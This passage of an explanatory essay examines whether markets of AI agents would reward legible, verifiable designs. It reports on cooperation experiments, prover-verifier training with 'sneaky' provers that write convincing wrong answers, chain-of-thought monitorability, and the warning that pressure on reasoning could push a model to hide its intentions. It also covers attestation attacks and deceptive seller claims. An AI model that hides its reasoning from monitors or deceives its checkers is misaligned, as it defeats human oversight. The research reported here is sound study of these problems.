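| Arrangement | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | -0.13 | 0.09 |
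| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Partner's record | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Partner's record and earlier partners' records | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models almost always defected. This fits premise 1 to the extent that they didn't cooperate blindly. After applying replicator dynamics, the average score reached at least 0.99 with repeated play, mediators or contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no arrangement.

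Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators may have worked best because agents could easily understand what these mechanisms changed. Records require an agent to interpret others' past behaviour, and the models cooperated less when they were given more of this information.

If an agent can read a contract that makes cooperation the best choice for any self-interested partner, it has less need to know how that partner works. The neural laptop seller could compete on equal terms by agreeing to compensate buyers for late or faulty machines. Such contracts weaken premise 1 wherever they can be enforced. In the experiment, enforcement was automatic and players' actions were never in dispute, which is often not true of real trade.

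Tewolde and colleagues also used a model to look for 15 kinds of justification in the agents' reasoning. One of them, choosing a simple, clear strategy so that others could understand or anticipate it, almost never appeared. The agents had little reason to think about clarity when their partners couldn't see their strategies, but it can help in repeated play even then. Glass's announcement lists clarity among the lessons of the 1980 tournament that tit for tat won.

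### How buyers' agents choose sellers

In a market, a buyer can deal with whichever seller it finds easiest to check, an option the evolutionary models left out. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market where buyers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with sellers' agents, receive offers and pay. Buyers gain only if an offer includes everything they asked for, and they gain more if the price is low.

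As buyers, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search system showed them the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. The total benefit to customers also fell as the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few sellers, however many they could see.

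Sellers' speed mattered most. Buyers accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and warn that sellers could gain more from faster replies than from better products.

This isn't selection for legibility, because the buyers never examined how a seller's agent worked, but it could still favour simple designs by accident. The laptop seller with a short public rule can reply almost instantly, while the neural seller may need time to find a better laptop. The simple seller would then win most customers even if nobody read its rule.

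Some buyers also trusted claims that they hadn't checked. When a seller's description included invented awards or customer reviews, weaker models such as GPT-OSS-20B paid that seller more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. If most buyers behave like the weaker models, a false certificate may earn a seller as much as a true one.

### Whether models reward transparency

Language models can read a partner's strategy and respond to it, but none of these experiments shows a model accepting a worse deal to have a partner it can understand. None of them varied legibility while holding capability and intent fixed and then measured what agents earned. The scrambled programs come closest, since each behaved exactly like the original, but the models only had to predict the programs' behaviour, and their predictions didn't affect any payoffs.

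The missing experiment would give buyers' agents a choice between two sellers whose programs behave identically, one written plainly and the other scrambled. It would measure how much better the scrambled seller's offer must be before buyers choose it. Repeating this while copying sellers in proportion to their earnings would show whether the plain design spreads and how large an advantage in capability would stop it.

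## What making an AI system legible costs in capability

A plainly written program does the same job as a scrambled copy, so choosing the plain one sacrifices no capability. Large neural networks have no such plain version, and making one easier to check may also make it perform worse. A legible design spreads only if the deals that legibility brings are worth more than the lost performance.

The neural laptop seller could become more legible by backing each offer with an explanation that a buyer's agent can check, or by letting buyers read the reasoning it writes before it settles on an offer. Its builder could also design the network so that inspectors can see what its parts do. An explanation may show only that today's laptop is a fair deal, while the reasoning and the network could also help a buyer predict how the seller will behave next time.

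### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

Language models solve hard problems better when they write out the steps, but training them only for right answers can make the steps useless to anyone else. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

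Kirchner and colleagues then tried a training method with two models, a prover that writes solutions and a verifier that scores them. The verifier's initial training, or pretraining, used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Each round of the new training works as follows.

1. The researchers collect correct and incorrect solutions from the prover. The verifier learns from these to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
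2. The prover trains on a separate set of problems, with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns one for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the convincing wrong ones, to the verifier's training material. They then start the next round with a fresh verifier, which has now seen the old tricks.

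Ideally, the verifier accepts all of the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues limited the rejection requirement to such provers because they wanted to know whether one intelligent system can trust another of a known size, architecture and training. A buyer's agent that knows which design it is dealing with faces a similar question.

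Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that the verifier would accept. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training.

The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained just for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at 60% and 80%, so the prover gave twice as many wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

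Some of the loss may be avoidable. The prover had to reason and explain in the same text, so messy reasoning could reduce its reward even if it led to the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and another rewrite the solution for the reader.

Kim and Lee built such a system with smaller models. They first trained a solver for accuracy, then left it unchanged. A translator then learned to turn the solver's work into a form that the verifier could check, with a penalty for changing the answer. They proved that at the equilibrium of this game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier makes no mistakes. In practice, the translator kept the answer on 99.8% of test problems. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the translator 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy.

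A prover that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the older way reached 22.3%. The older method is probably better than that figure suggests, because this prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to judge. The result therefore shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of how much legibility the translator adds.

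Using a translator also means running a second model for every answer, and the translator's explanation doesn't have to match how the solver reached that answer. This hardly matters in maths, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found it. But the laptop seller's translator might show that a price is lower than its competitors' without showing why the seller chose that price or whether it would do so again. The training also needs problems with known answers, and there are none for whether a seller will treat its next customer well.

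### Whether stronger models are harder to follow

If training for correct answers makes solutions harder to read, the best models might be the least legible. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for this pattern in 12 open models. They collected more than 84,000 pieces of written reasoning about competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each piece off at many points and gave the beginning to a much weaker model to finish. The reasoning's transfer utility is how often the weaker model reaches the right answer, averaged over all the cut-off points. Reasoning that skips steps tends to score badly because the weaker model can't fill the gaps.

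More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, and ranked 11th in transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first and third in transfer utility. The overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests with its claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest.

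Length correlated more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words) and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and came second. In these models, the main drawback of legible reasoning seems to be extra computation and waiting time rather than lower accuracy. But the models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show what any one of them would lose by becoming more legible.

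Transfer utility seems to matter for checking, at least in maths. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to spot wrong solutions and scored them on a scale where 1 means they caught every error and raised no false alarms. On mistakes the stronger models had made naturally, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.80 when checking Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 when checking GPT-OSS-120B. On the science questions, transfer utility no longer predicted how well the checkers did once the researchers controlled for length. They attribute this to the weak models knowing too little science to check the answers, however clear the reasoning was.

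### Reasoning that shows what a model will do

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can also reveal why it acts as it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent used a hint or cheated on a task. In almost every setting it tested, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and answers.

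OpenAI studied how monitorability changes with model size by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred. It gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasons at length can match the scores of a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a large model can do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that it doesn't write out.

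Using the small model usually takes more computation, though. Suppose a large model uses 1 unit of computation per token and writes 500 tokens. A model a quarter of its size uses 0.25 units per token but might need 4,000 tokens to do equally well, which raises the total from 500 units to 1,000. With 1,000 units, the large model could have written 1,000 tokens and scored somewhat higher. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and this lost performance. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the real loss in performance as small.

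OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The comparison also leaves out how long users wait. Buyers in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market usually took the first offer, so a seller that writes 4,000 tokens before making its offer could lose the sale before anybody reads its reasoning.

Other results suggest that a model can stay monitorable without losing much capability. During two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, monitorability stayed about the same or rose slightly as the models became more capable. Asking a model follow-up questions about its answer also made it easier to monitor, and an owner would need the extra computation only when somebody wanted a closer look.

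Companies also have a reason to shorten reasoning, because every token costs money. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured how much this reduces legibility. They trained three small open models to reason more briefly, using different methods and length targets, for a total of 15 cases.

Other models then tried to predict what the trained models would do. For example, a predictor is given a patient's details and the trained model's diagnosis, and has to predict that model's diagnosis for a similar patient. It does this once without the reasoning behind the original diagnosis and once with it. The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the reasoning removes. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, the reasoning removes a third of the errors.

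A trading partner would want to make a similar prediction. Even before the training, reading the reasoning removed only 30% to 38% of the errors. Shorter reasoning reduced this share significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. For Olmo3-7B, one method made the reasoning about 70% shorter and lowered the share from 38% to around 21%. For Qwen3-8B, another method made the reasoning 65% shorter, and the share rose from 30% to 33%. Some builders could therefore save most of the tokens without losing legibility, while others would have to keep the long reasoning to stay as predictable as before.

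Most of the damage came from inconsistency. After training, many of the models more often gave different answers to the same question on different tries, and no explanation can help a predictor anticipate that variation. The original Olmo3-7B, for example, diagnosed diabetes in every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and in 1% of the others. After one kind of training, it diagnosed diabetes in about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose, although prediabetic glucose was still the main risk factor in its reasoning. A seller this erratic would be hard to verify even if its explanations were clear.

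Monitorability declined less. A monitor could usually still tell whether a user's opinion or a misleading hint had influenced the answer, perhaps because mentioning the influence takes only a sentence. Monitoring became noticeably harder only in some cases where training had compressed the reasoning very heavily.

These measurements might not carry over to a market that rewards readable reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning because monitoring works only while the reasoning stays informative and legible. If partners preferred agents with readable reasoning, builders would have a motive to apply that pressure. Kirchner and colleagues warned that such pressure could limit performance and encourage a model to hide its intentions. Selection for readable reasoning could therefore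 make the reasoning easier to read but less informative.

### Networks that inspectors can read

An inspector who understood the network itself wouldn't have to rely on anything it writes. A neural network is made of units called neurons, connected by weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. Language models use a type of network called a transformer. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, most weights are active, and a single weight may contribute to many unrelated behaviours.

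In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most of the weights have to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need and called what remained the task's circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. When they removed only the circuit, the model did very badly at the task, which is good evidence that the model relied on the circuit to do it.

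*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had explanations of their own, which wasn't true of dense models. The zeros need no explanation, so an inspector can account for a large part of the network.

Sparsity reduces capability because a weight of zero contributes nothing to the model's output. A sparse model generally has to be larger than a dense one to predict text equally well. The circuits also carry out tasks much simpler than negotiating over laptops. A builder who needed a competitive sales agent today would probably lose far more capability by making the agent's network sparse than by adding a translator.

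Gao and colleagues also tried keeping an existing dense model and training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that convert each model's internal state into the other's. The training aimed to make any mixture of layers from the two models work well. Like Kim and Lee's translator, this leaves the capable system as it is and adds something easier to read. But a buyer's agent that inspected the sparse model would be examining a model similar to the seller, not the seller itself, so the check would be reliable only if the two models always behaved alike.

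The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without showing that there is one. Rudin's case is strongest for data that already come in meaningful categories, such as a customer's age or number of past orders, where simple rules often predict about as well as complicated models. Setting a laptop's price from its cost and the stock in the warehouse is probably a task of this kind, but the seller with the short public rule would be no help in working out what a customer wants from a rambling message. Kim and Lee's result still supports Rudin's general point, since much of the seemingly unavoidable loss of capability may have come from the training method.

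Dense networks may also be more readable than researchers had thought. Because a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activity into more interpretable units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons give an equally sparse description, with few of them mattering at a time, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

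This is compatible with the finding that single weights in dense models are hard to explain, because a neuron can have a clear role even if none of the many weights feeding into it does. Sparsity doesn't guarantee that an inspector can tell what each neuron is for, but it reduces the number of neurons to examine. Tracing circuits doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce its capability, but it does require more work from the inspector.

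### The measured costs

The costs are in different units, so it isn't possible to put all the methods in order from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What became legible | To whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier training (Kirchner and colleagues) | Solutions to grade-school maths problems | Much smaller models, and people with 45 seconds per solution | Half of the gain in accuracy; about 60% correct instead of 80% |
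| Separate translator (Kim and Lee) | Solutions to grade-school maths problems | A smaller model; no test with people | 56.9% correct instead of 57.0%, plus running a second model |
| Smaller model that reasons for longer (OpenAI) | Reasons for the model's behaviour | Models that read the reasoning | More computation, or slightly lower performance for the same computation |
| Keeping long reasoning (Lewis-Lim and colleagues) | How the model will answer similar questions | Larger models | Tokens that shorter reasoning would have saved; shortening did no significant harm in 4 of 15 cases |
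| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Circuits for simple tasks | Researchers | A larger model, or weaker language ability at the same size |
| Tracing neurons (Arora and colleagues) | Circuits in existing models | Researchers with tracing software | No loss of capability; more work for the inspector |

### When the checker is as capable as the agent

The prover-verifier results come from checkers that were much weaker than the prover or had very little time. AI agents that trade with each other will often be about equally capable, so they could lose less capability by being legible. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this can still follow the reasoning. The more two agents both know, the less either has to write down, so an agent dealing with its equals could leave out many of the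 tokens that a weaker checker would need. A capable checker would also know the science that the weak models in Roytburg and colleagues' experiment lacked.

Reasoning that a person can't follow may still make sense to another monitor, such as an AI. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats monitorability by a human as a lower bound. A builder who insists on human readability might give up a lot of capability for something its agent's trading partners don't need.

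However, capable checkers may also reward legibility less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues chose not to use the strongest models as predictors because these already predict well without seeing any reasoning, so seeing it would improve their predictions less. As with the scrambled programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study, a legible design then has little advantage over an opaque one, even if making it legible barely reduces capability.

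An equally capable checker can also be easier to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became very accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict a verifier's mistakes when the two are very similar, though they couldn't rule out that different training settings would have given a better result. If trading agents have the same problem, equally capable agents might lose little capability by being legible to each other only because their checks are worse.

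A capable agent may not be much better at reading another network's weights, since a model that is good at maths or bargaining doesn't automatically understand how networks like itself work. It could use the same tracing software as human researchers, but we don't know how much better than them it would do.

Most markets will probably contain agents of very different abilities. A seller that wants to deal with buyers' weaker agents has to explain itself in terms they can follow, and a translator could let it do this without losing accuracy. But if most of its income comes from agents as capable as itself, it has little reason to provide those explanations, and people may then be unable to follow what it is doing.

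## What it costs to verify agents in a large population

A buyer has to spend effort checking a seller, however well the seller explains itself. The total work grows quickly with the size of the market. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs, so they would carry out about a trillion analyses if each agent analysed every other from scratch. Most pairs will never meet, but even an agent with 10,000 partners doesn't have the resources to study each one closely.

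Agents can avoid most of this work if many of them run the same design. An inspector analyses the design once and then only has to confirm that each new partner runs it.

This works best for properties that don't depend on who the partner is. The twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied form 78 pairings to check, counting each program's pairing with its own copy, and a thousand designs would form about 500,000. But a property such as "delivers whatever the customer paid for" needs only one proof per design, or a thousand in all. The theorem that DUPOC never cooperates with a defector is one example, because it covers every possible opponent.

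### When a design is worth analysing

Suppose that analysing a design costs an inspector 1,000 units and that confirming one agent's design costs 0.1. Cooperation is worth 2 units, as before, and the inspector expects 10,000 encounters. If a share *x* of these are with agents of that design, the inspector gains a net 1.9 units from each, or 19,000*x* overall. The analysis is worthwhile if this is more than 1,000, which requires a share above about 5.3%.

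| Design's share | Encounters | Cost of analysis per encounter | Inspector's total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 0.33 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.00 | 900 |
| 6% | 600 | 1.67 | 140 |
| 5% | 500 | 2.00 | -50 |
| 1% | 100 | 10.00 | -810 |

No more than 18 or 19 designs can be common enough to be worth analysing at once. In a market with ten equally common designs, the inspector analyses all ten and gains 9,000. With a hundred equally common designs, it analyses none and gains nothing, even if every agent would have cooperated.

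Legibility makes a design easier to analyse. A design with a 1% share is worth analysing only if the analysis takes less than 190 units, but for a design with a 30% share the limit is 5,700. The more common design can therefore be up to thirty times as hard to analyse and still find partners. Legibility matters most to new designs, because established ones are common enough to find partners even when they are harder to analyse.

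Updates make this harder. If a design goes through ten versions during the 10,000 encounters, and each needs a full analysis, the design must have more than 53% of the market for analysing it to be worthwhile. Builders could avoid this by not changing the part that partners rely on, or by making it possible to analyse only the changes.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

In this model, common designs are easier to trust, so they earn more and become more common still. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses the same kind of feedback between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the example of an island where people have just got cars and can drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance,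 everybody else joins it, whether or not it is better.

In the main model, two kinds of adopter arrive in random order. Each kind naturally prefers a different technology, but each adopter chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment. Suppose adopters value their favourite 2 units above its rival, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once one technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who would naturally prefer the other choose it, so its lead can only grow. Small accidents early on decide which technology wins, and later incentives may be too weak to reverse the result.

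Verification could lock in a design in a similar way. If two designs start with shares of 6% and 4%, lone inspectors analyse only the first. The second gets no cooperation from them, so it has to produce 2 units more per encounter to keep up. Arthur found that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse, and builders may well pick a design because they expect inspectors to know it already. Tools add to the effect, because inspection software written for one type of network is more valuable when more agents use that type. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* notes that a railway gauge is likewise more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

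But Arthur's model assumes that nobody can price or promote a technology strategically, whereas a newcomer's builder could pay for the analysis. If 100 inspectors would each meet the new design 100 times, their cooperation is worth 20,000 units to it, twenty times the price of one analysis. The inspectors would still have to accept the result. A machine-checkable proof is ideal because they can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. Test results are less convincing, since the builder could have left out the bad ones.

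A sceptical article on FindLaw points out that economists use "lock-in" to mean being stuck with something inferior even though people know of a better alternative and could switch at little expense. Switching software is often easy. If buyers know that an unverified design is better, somebody can profit by getting it verified. I think lock-in is more likely when nobody can tell that the design is better until somebody pays for the analysis.

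### Certificates

Inspectors can also split the work. If 100 of them divide the 1,000 units for one analysis equally, each contributes 10, and a design is worth analysing once its share is above about 0.05%. The market then has room for up to 1,900 verified designs instead of 19. But all 100 inspectors now rely on one certifier and will repeat any mistake it makes.

Sharing also makes a second opinion practical. Each inspector would spend 20 units on two independent analyses, which would raise the threshold only to about 0.11%. Inspectors who rely on a single certifier are therefore choosing to save a little more, at least where two competent certifiers exist.

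Certificates also weaken the selection for legibility. Suppose one design takes 500 units to analyse, another takes 1,000, and each has a 10% share of the population. For an inspector working alone, the harder design takes an extra 0.5 units per encounter. If 100 inspectors share the analysis, the difference falls to 0.005 units each, which even a tiny advantage in capability would outweigh. A design still has to be legible enough for the certifier to analyse, but beyond that its builder gains very little by making it simpler.

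### What it takes to prove things about software

The best-known measurement of the effort needed for formal verification comes from seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Few companies would do that much work to verify a shopping agent.

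Language models have made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

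According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment. This is a much weaker result than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does what its specification requires. A seller's software could pass the weaker check and still cheat customers.

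Nobody has to read millions of lines of proof if a program can check them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. A reader who trusts the Lean checker and the underlying logic library needs to study only ten definitions in the 159,000 lines of Duclaux and colleagues' work.

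Three quarters of the lines in their work set up the proof system and establish the bounded Löb theorem. The outcomes of the 78 pairings took another 20,000 lines, or about 260 each. Verifying the first program in such a framework takes a great deal of work, but verifying later ones takes far less if they fit the framework. This gives agents written in a familiar style an advantage even if their exact design is new.

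### Neural networks

An agent usually consists of a neural network and ordinary software that connects it to tools, accounts and other agents. The methods above apply to the software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus caution that such a run is very effective at finding bugs but doesn't establish that the code is correct.

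If a spending limit or refund rule is written into the ordinary software, a proof about it can hold for every possible output of the network. An inspector can then be sure that the agent never pays more than $100, even if the inspector knows nothing about how the agent chooses a laptop. The quality of that choice and the honesty of the agent's description of a laptop depend on the network.

Proving properties of neural networks is much harder. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford showed that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. They still proved properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. A rule like "turn left if another plane approaches from the right" is easy to state in terms of those inputs, but "treats customers honestly"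 has no such definition in terms of the words a language model reads and writes.

Cryptographic proofs address the narrower problem of whether a particular model produced a particular output. The model's owner first publishes a short code that commits them to one set of weights without revealing it. With each output, the owner supplies a proof that those weights produced it from the stated input. The buyer can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights or rerunning the model.

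Producing the proof is slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, a run that normally takes seconds at most. A seller that needed 15 minutes for each proof would probably lose most sales to faster rivals.

Occasional proofs would be more practical. If a proof costs 5 units, it isn't worth producing for a deal worth 2. But if the buyer demands a proof in one of every 50 encounters, chosen at random afterwards, the average cost is 0.1 units per encounter. Deterring a seller that gains 1 unit by cheating would then require a penalty of more than 50 units, such as a forfeited deposit.

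### Showing that the inspected code is the code that runs

Analysing an agent's design is useless if the agent can show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their terms, a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. If both players can do this, reading programs adds nothing, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players don't randomize.

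The same problem arises if a proof covers a copy of the code instead of the code itself. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents rewrote parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean. The agents tested each rewritten function against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, but the proofs are still about the rewritten version. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about the compiled program that the processor executes, so an inspector doesn't have to trust the compiler not to introduce errors after the check.

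The inspector still needs to know which program is on the other agent's computer. Hardware attestation provides evidence of this.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When a program starts in a protected area of the chip, the chip computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes.
3. The partner sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the fingerprint.
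4. The partner checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the design it has analysed.

The random number stops the agent from reusing an old report. Attestation takes very little time, so it could plausibly make confirming an agent's design as easy as the illustration assumes. Running a language model in a protected area needn't slow it down much either. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests on Nvidia's H100 chips.

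Attestation shows that a program is running, but it doesn't rule out other programs running too. A seller could let an honest, attested agent negotiate while a second program decides what to ship. The buyer can stop any other program from accepting a contract or moving money by requiring a signature that only the attested program can make. But the agent can't give a similar guarantee about what the warehouse ships.

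Partners also have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the memory traffic of servers with recent Intel and AMD chips. They extracted Intel attestation keys, which an attacker can use to forge reports. The attack requires physical access, which a dishonest agent's owner has if the agent runs on their own machine. A report is more convincing when the agent runs in the data centre of a cloud company that has no stake in the deal.

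### Whether cheaper verification still favours simple agents

Verification is taking less effort, which could reduce the advantage of simple designs. Suppose a simple design takes 500 units of effort to analyse, a complex one takes 5,000, and each makes up 10% of the population. A lone inspector can put up to 1,900 units into analysing either, so it deals only with the simple one. If analysis takes a tenth of the effort, the designs require 50 and 500 units, and the inspector deals with both. The complex design then gets the same cooperation as the simple one and keeps any advantage it has in capability.

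If proofs get cheaper, builders may make agents more complex until they are as hard to verify as before. Kleppmann expects cheaper proofs to lead people to verify much more software, and recent projects are more ambitious than seL4. Andrews and Zhang's agents have written 613,318 lines of Lean and covered 16% of CPython, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Leip's team chose x86 processors, which are harder to model than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's project but much more widely used. Tolmach and Klaus also report aiming at targets that were out of reach a few years ago.

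These examples suggest that verifiers use the savings to verify software people already use. They don't show software becoming simpler to make it easier to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with small codebases that many people use. Size and popularity both matter in the cost model too.

If proofs become easy to produce, agents could have complicated code, but simplicity may remain valuable in the specification, the statement of what the code should do. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and the assumptions behind them. A language model can write a million lines of proof that nobody reads, but the parties to a deal still have to agree on what the proof should show.

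### How websites, payment networks and marketplaces admit agents

Companies' schemes for admitting agents rely mostly on signatures. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites, proposed the basic one, Web Bot Auth, as an internet standard in 2025. An agent's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website can identify the operator from the signature, which is much harder to fake than the name a browser or bot gives for itself.

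| Scheme | What it certifies | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator's identity | Any operator that publishes a key |
| Cloudflare's signed agents | The operator's identity, and that the agent acts for a user | Operators that Cloudflare approves |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa's approval of the agent, and whether it wants to browse or buy | Agents that Visa approves |
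| ERC-8004 | The agent's identity, with optional ratings and checks of its work | Anyone who pays the fee to register |
| OAuth | A user's permission for a program to use an account | Programs that the account's provider accepts |

Cloudflare's first signed agents, in August 2025, included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Block's Goose. Websites can set rules for this group as a whole, so they don't have to examine each operator. Visa launched its protocol two months later, and it uses the same kind of signature. It also lets a merchant that receives a signed request learn whether the customer already has an account there.

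OAuth is an older standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on how to apply such standards to AI agents. Applying them would help a merchant confirm that a buyer's agent has permission to spend the buyer's money, but not that the agent will spend it sensibly.

ERC-8004, a proposal by developers on the Ethereum blockchain, comes closest to certifying behaviour. It has separate registers for agents' identities, customers' ratings and the results of independent checks. A checker might rerun an agent's work, examine a cryptographic proof or rely on hardware attestation. ERC-8004 acknowledges that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

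Some evidence suggests that agents without approval lose access. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking some of its traffic, accusing it of disguising its crawlers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misunderstood requests made on behalf of users. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent posed as an ordinary browser. In early 2026 eBay changed its user agreement to ban agents that place orders without human review unless eBay has given permission.

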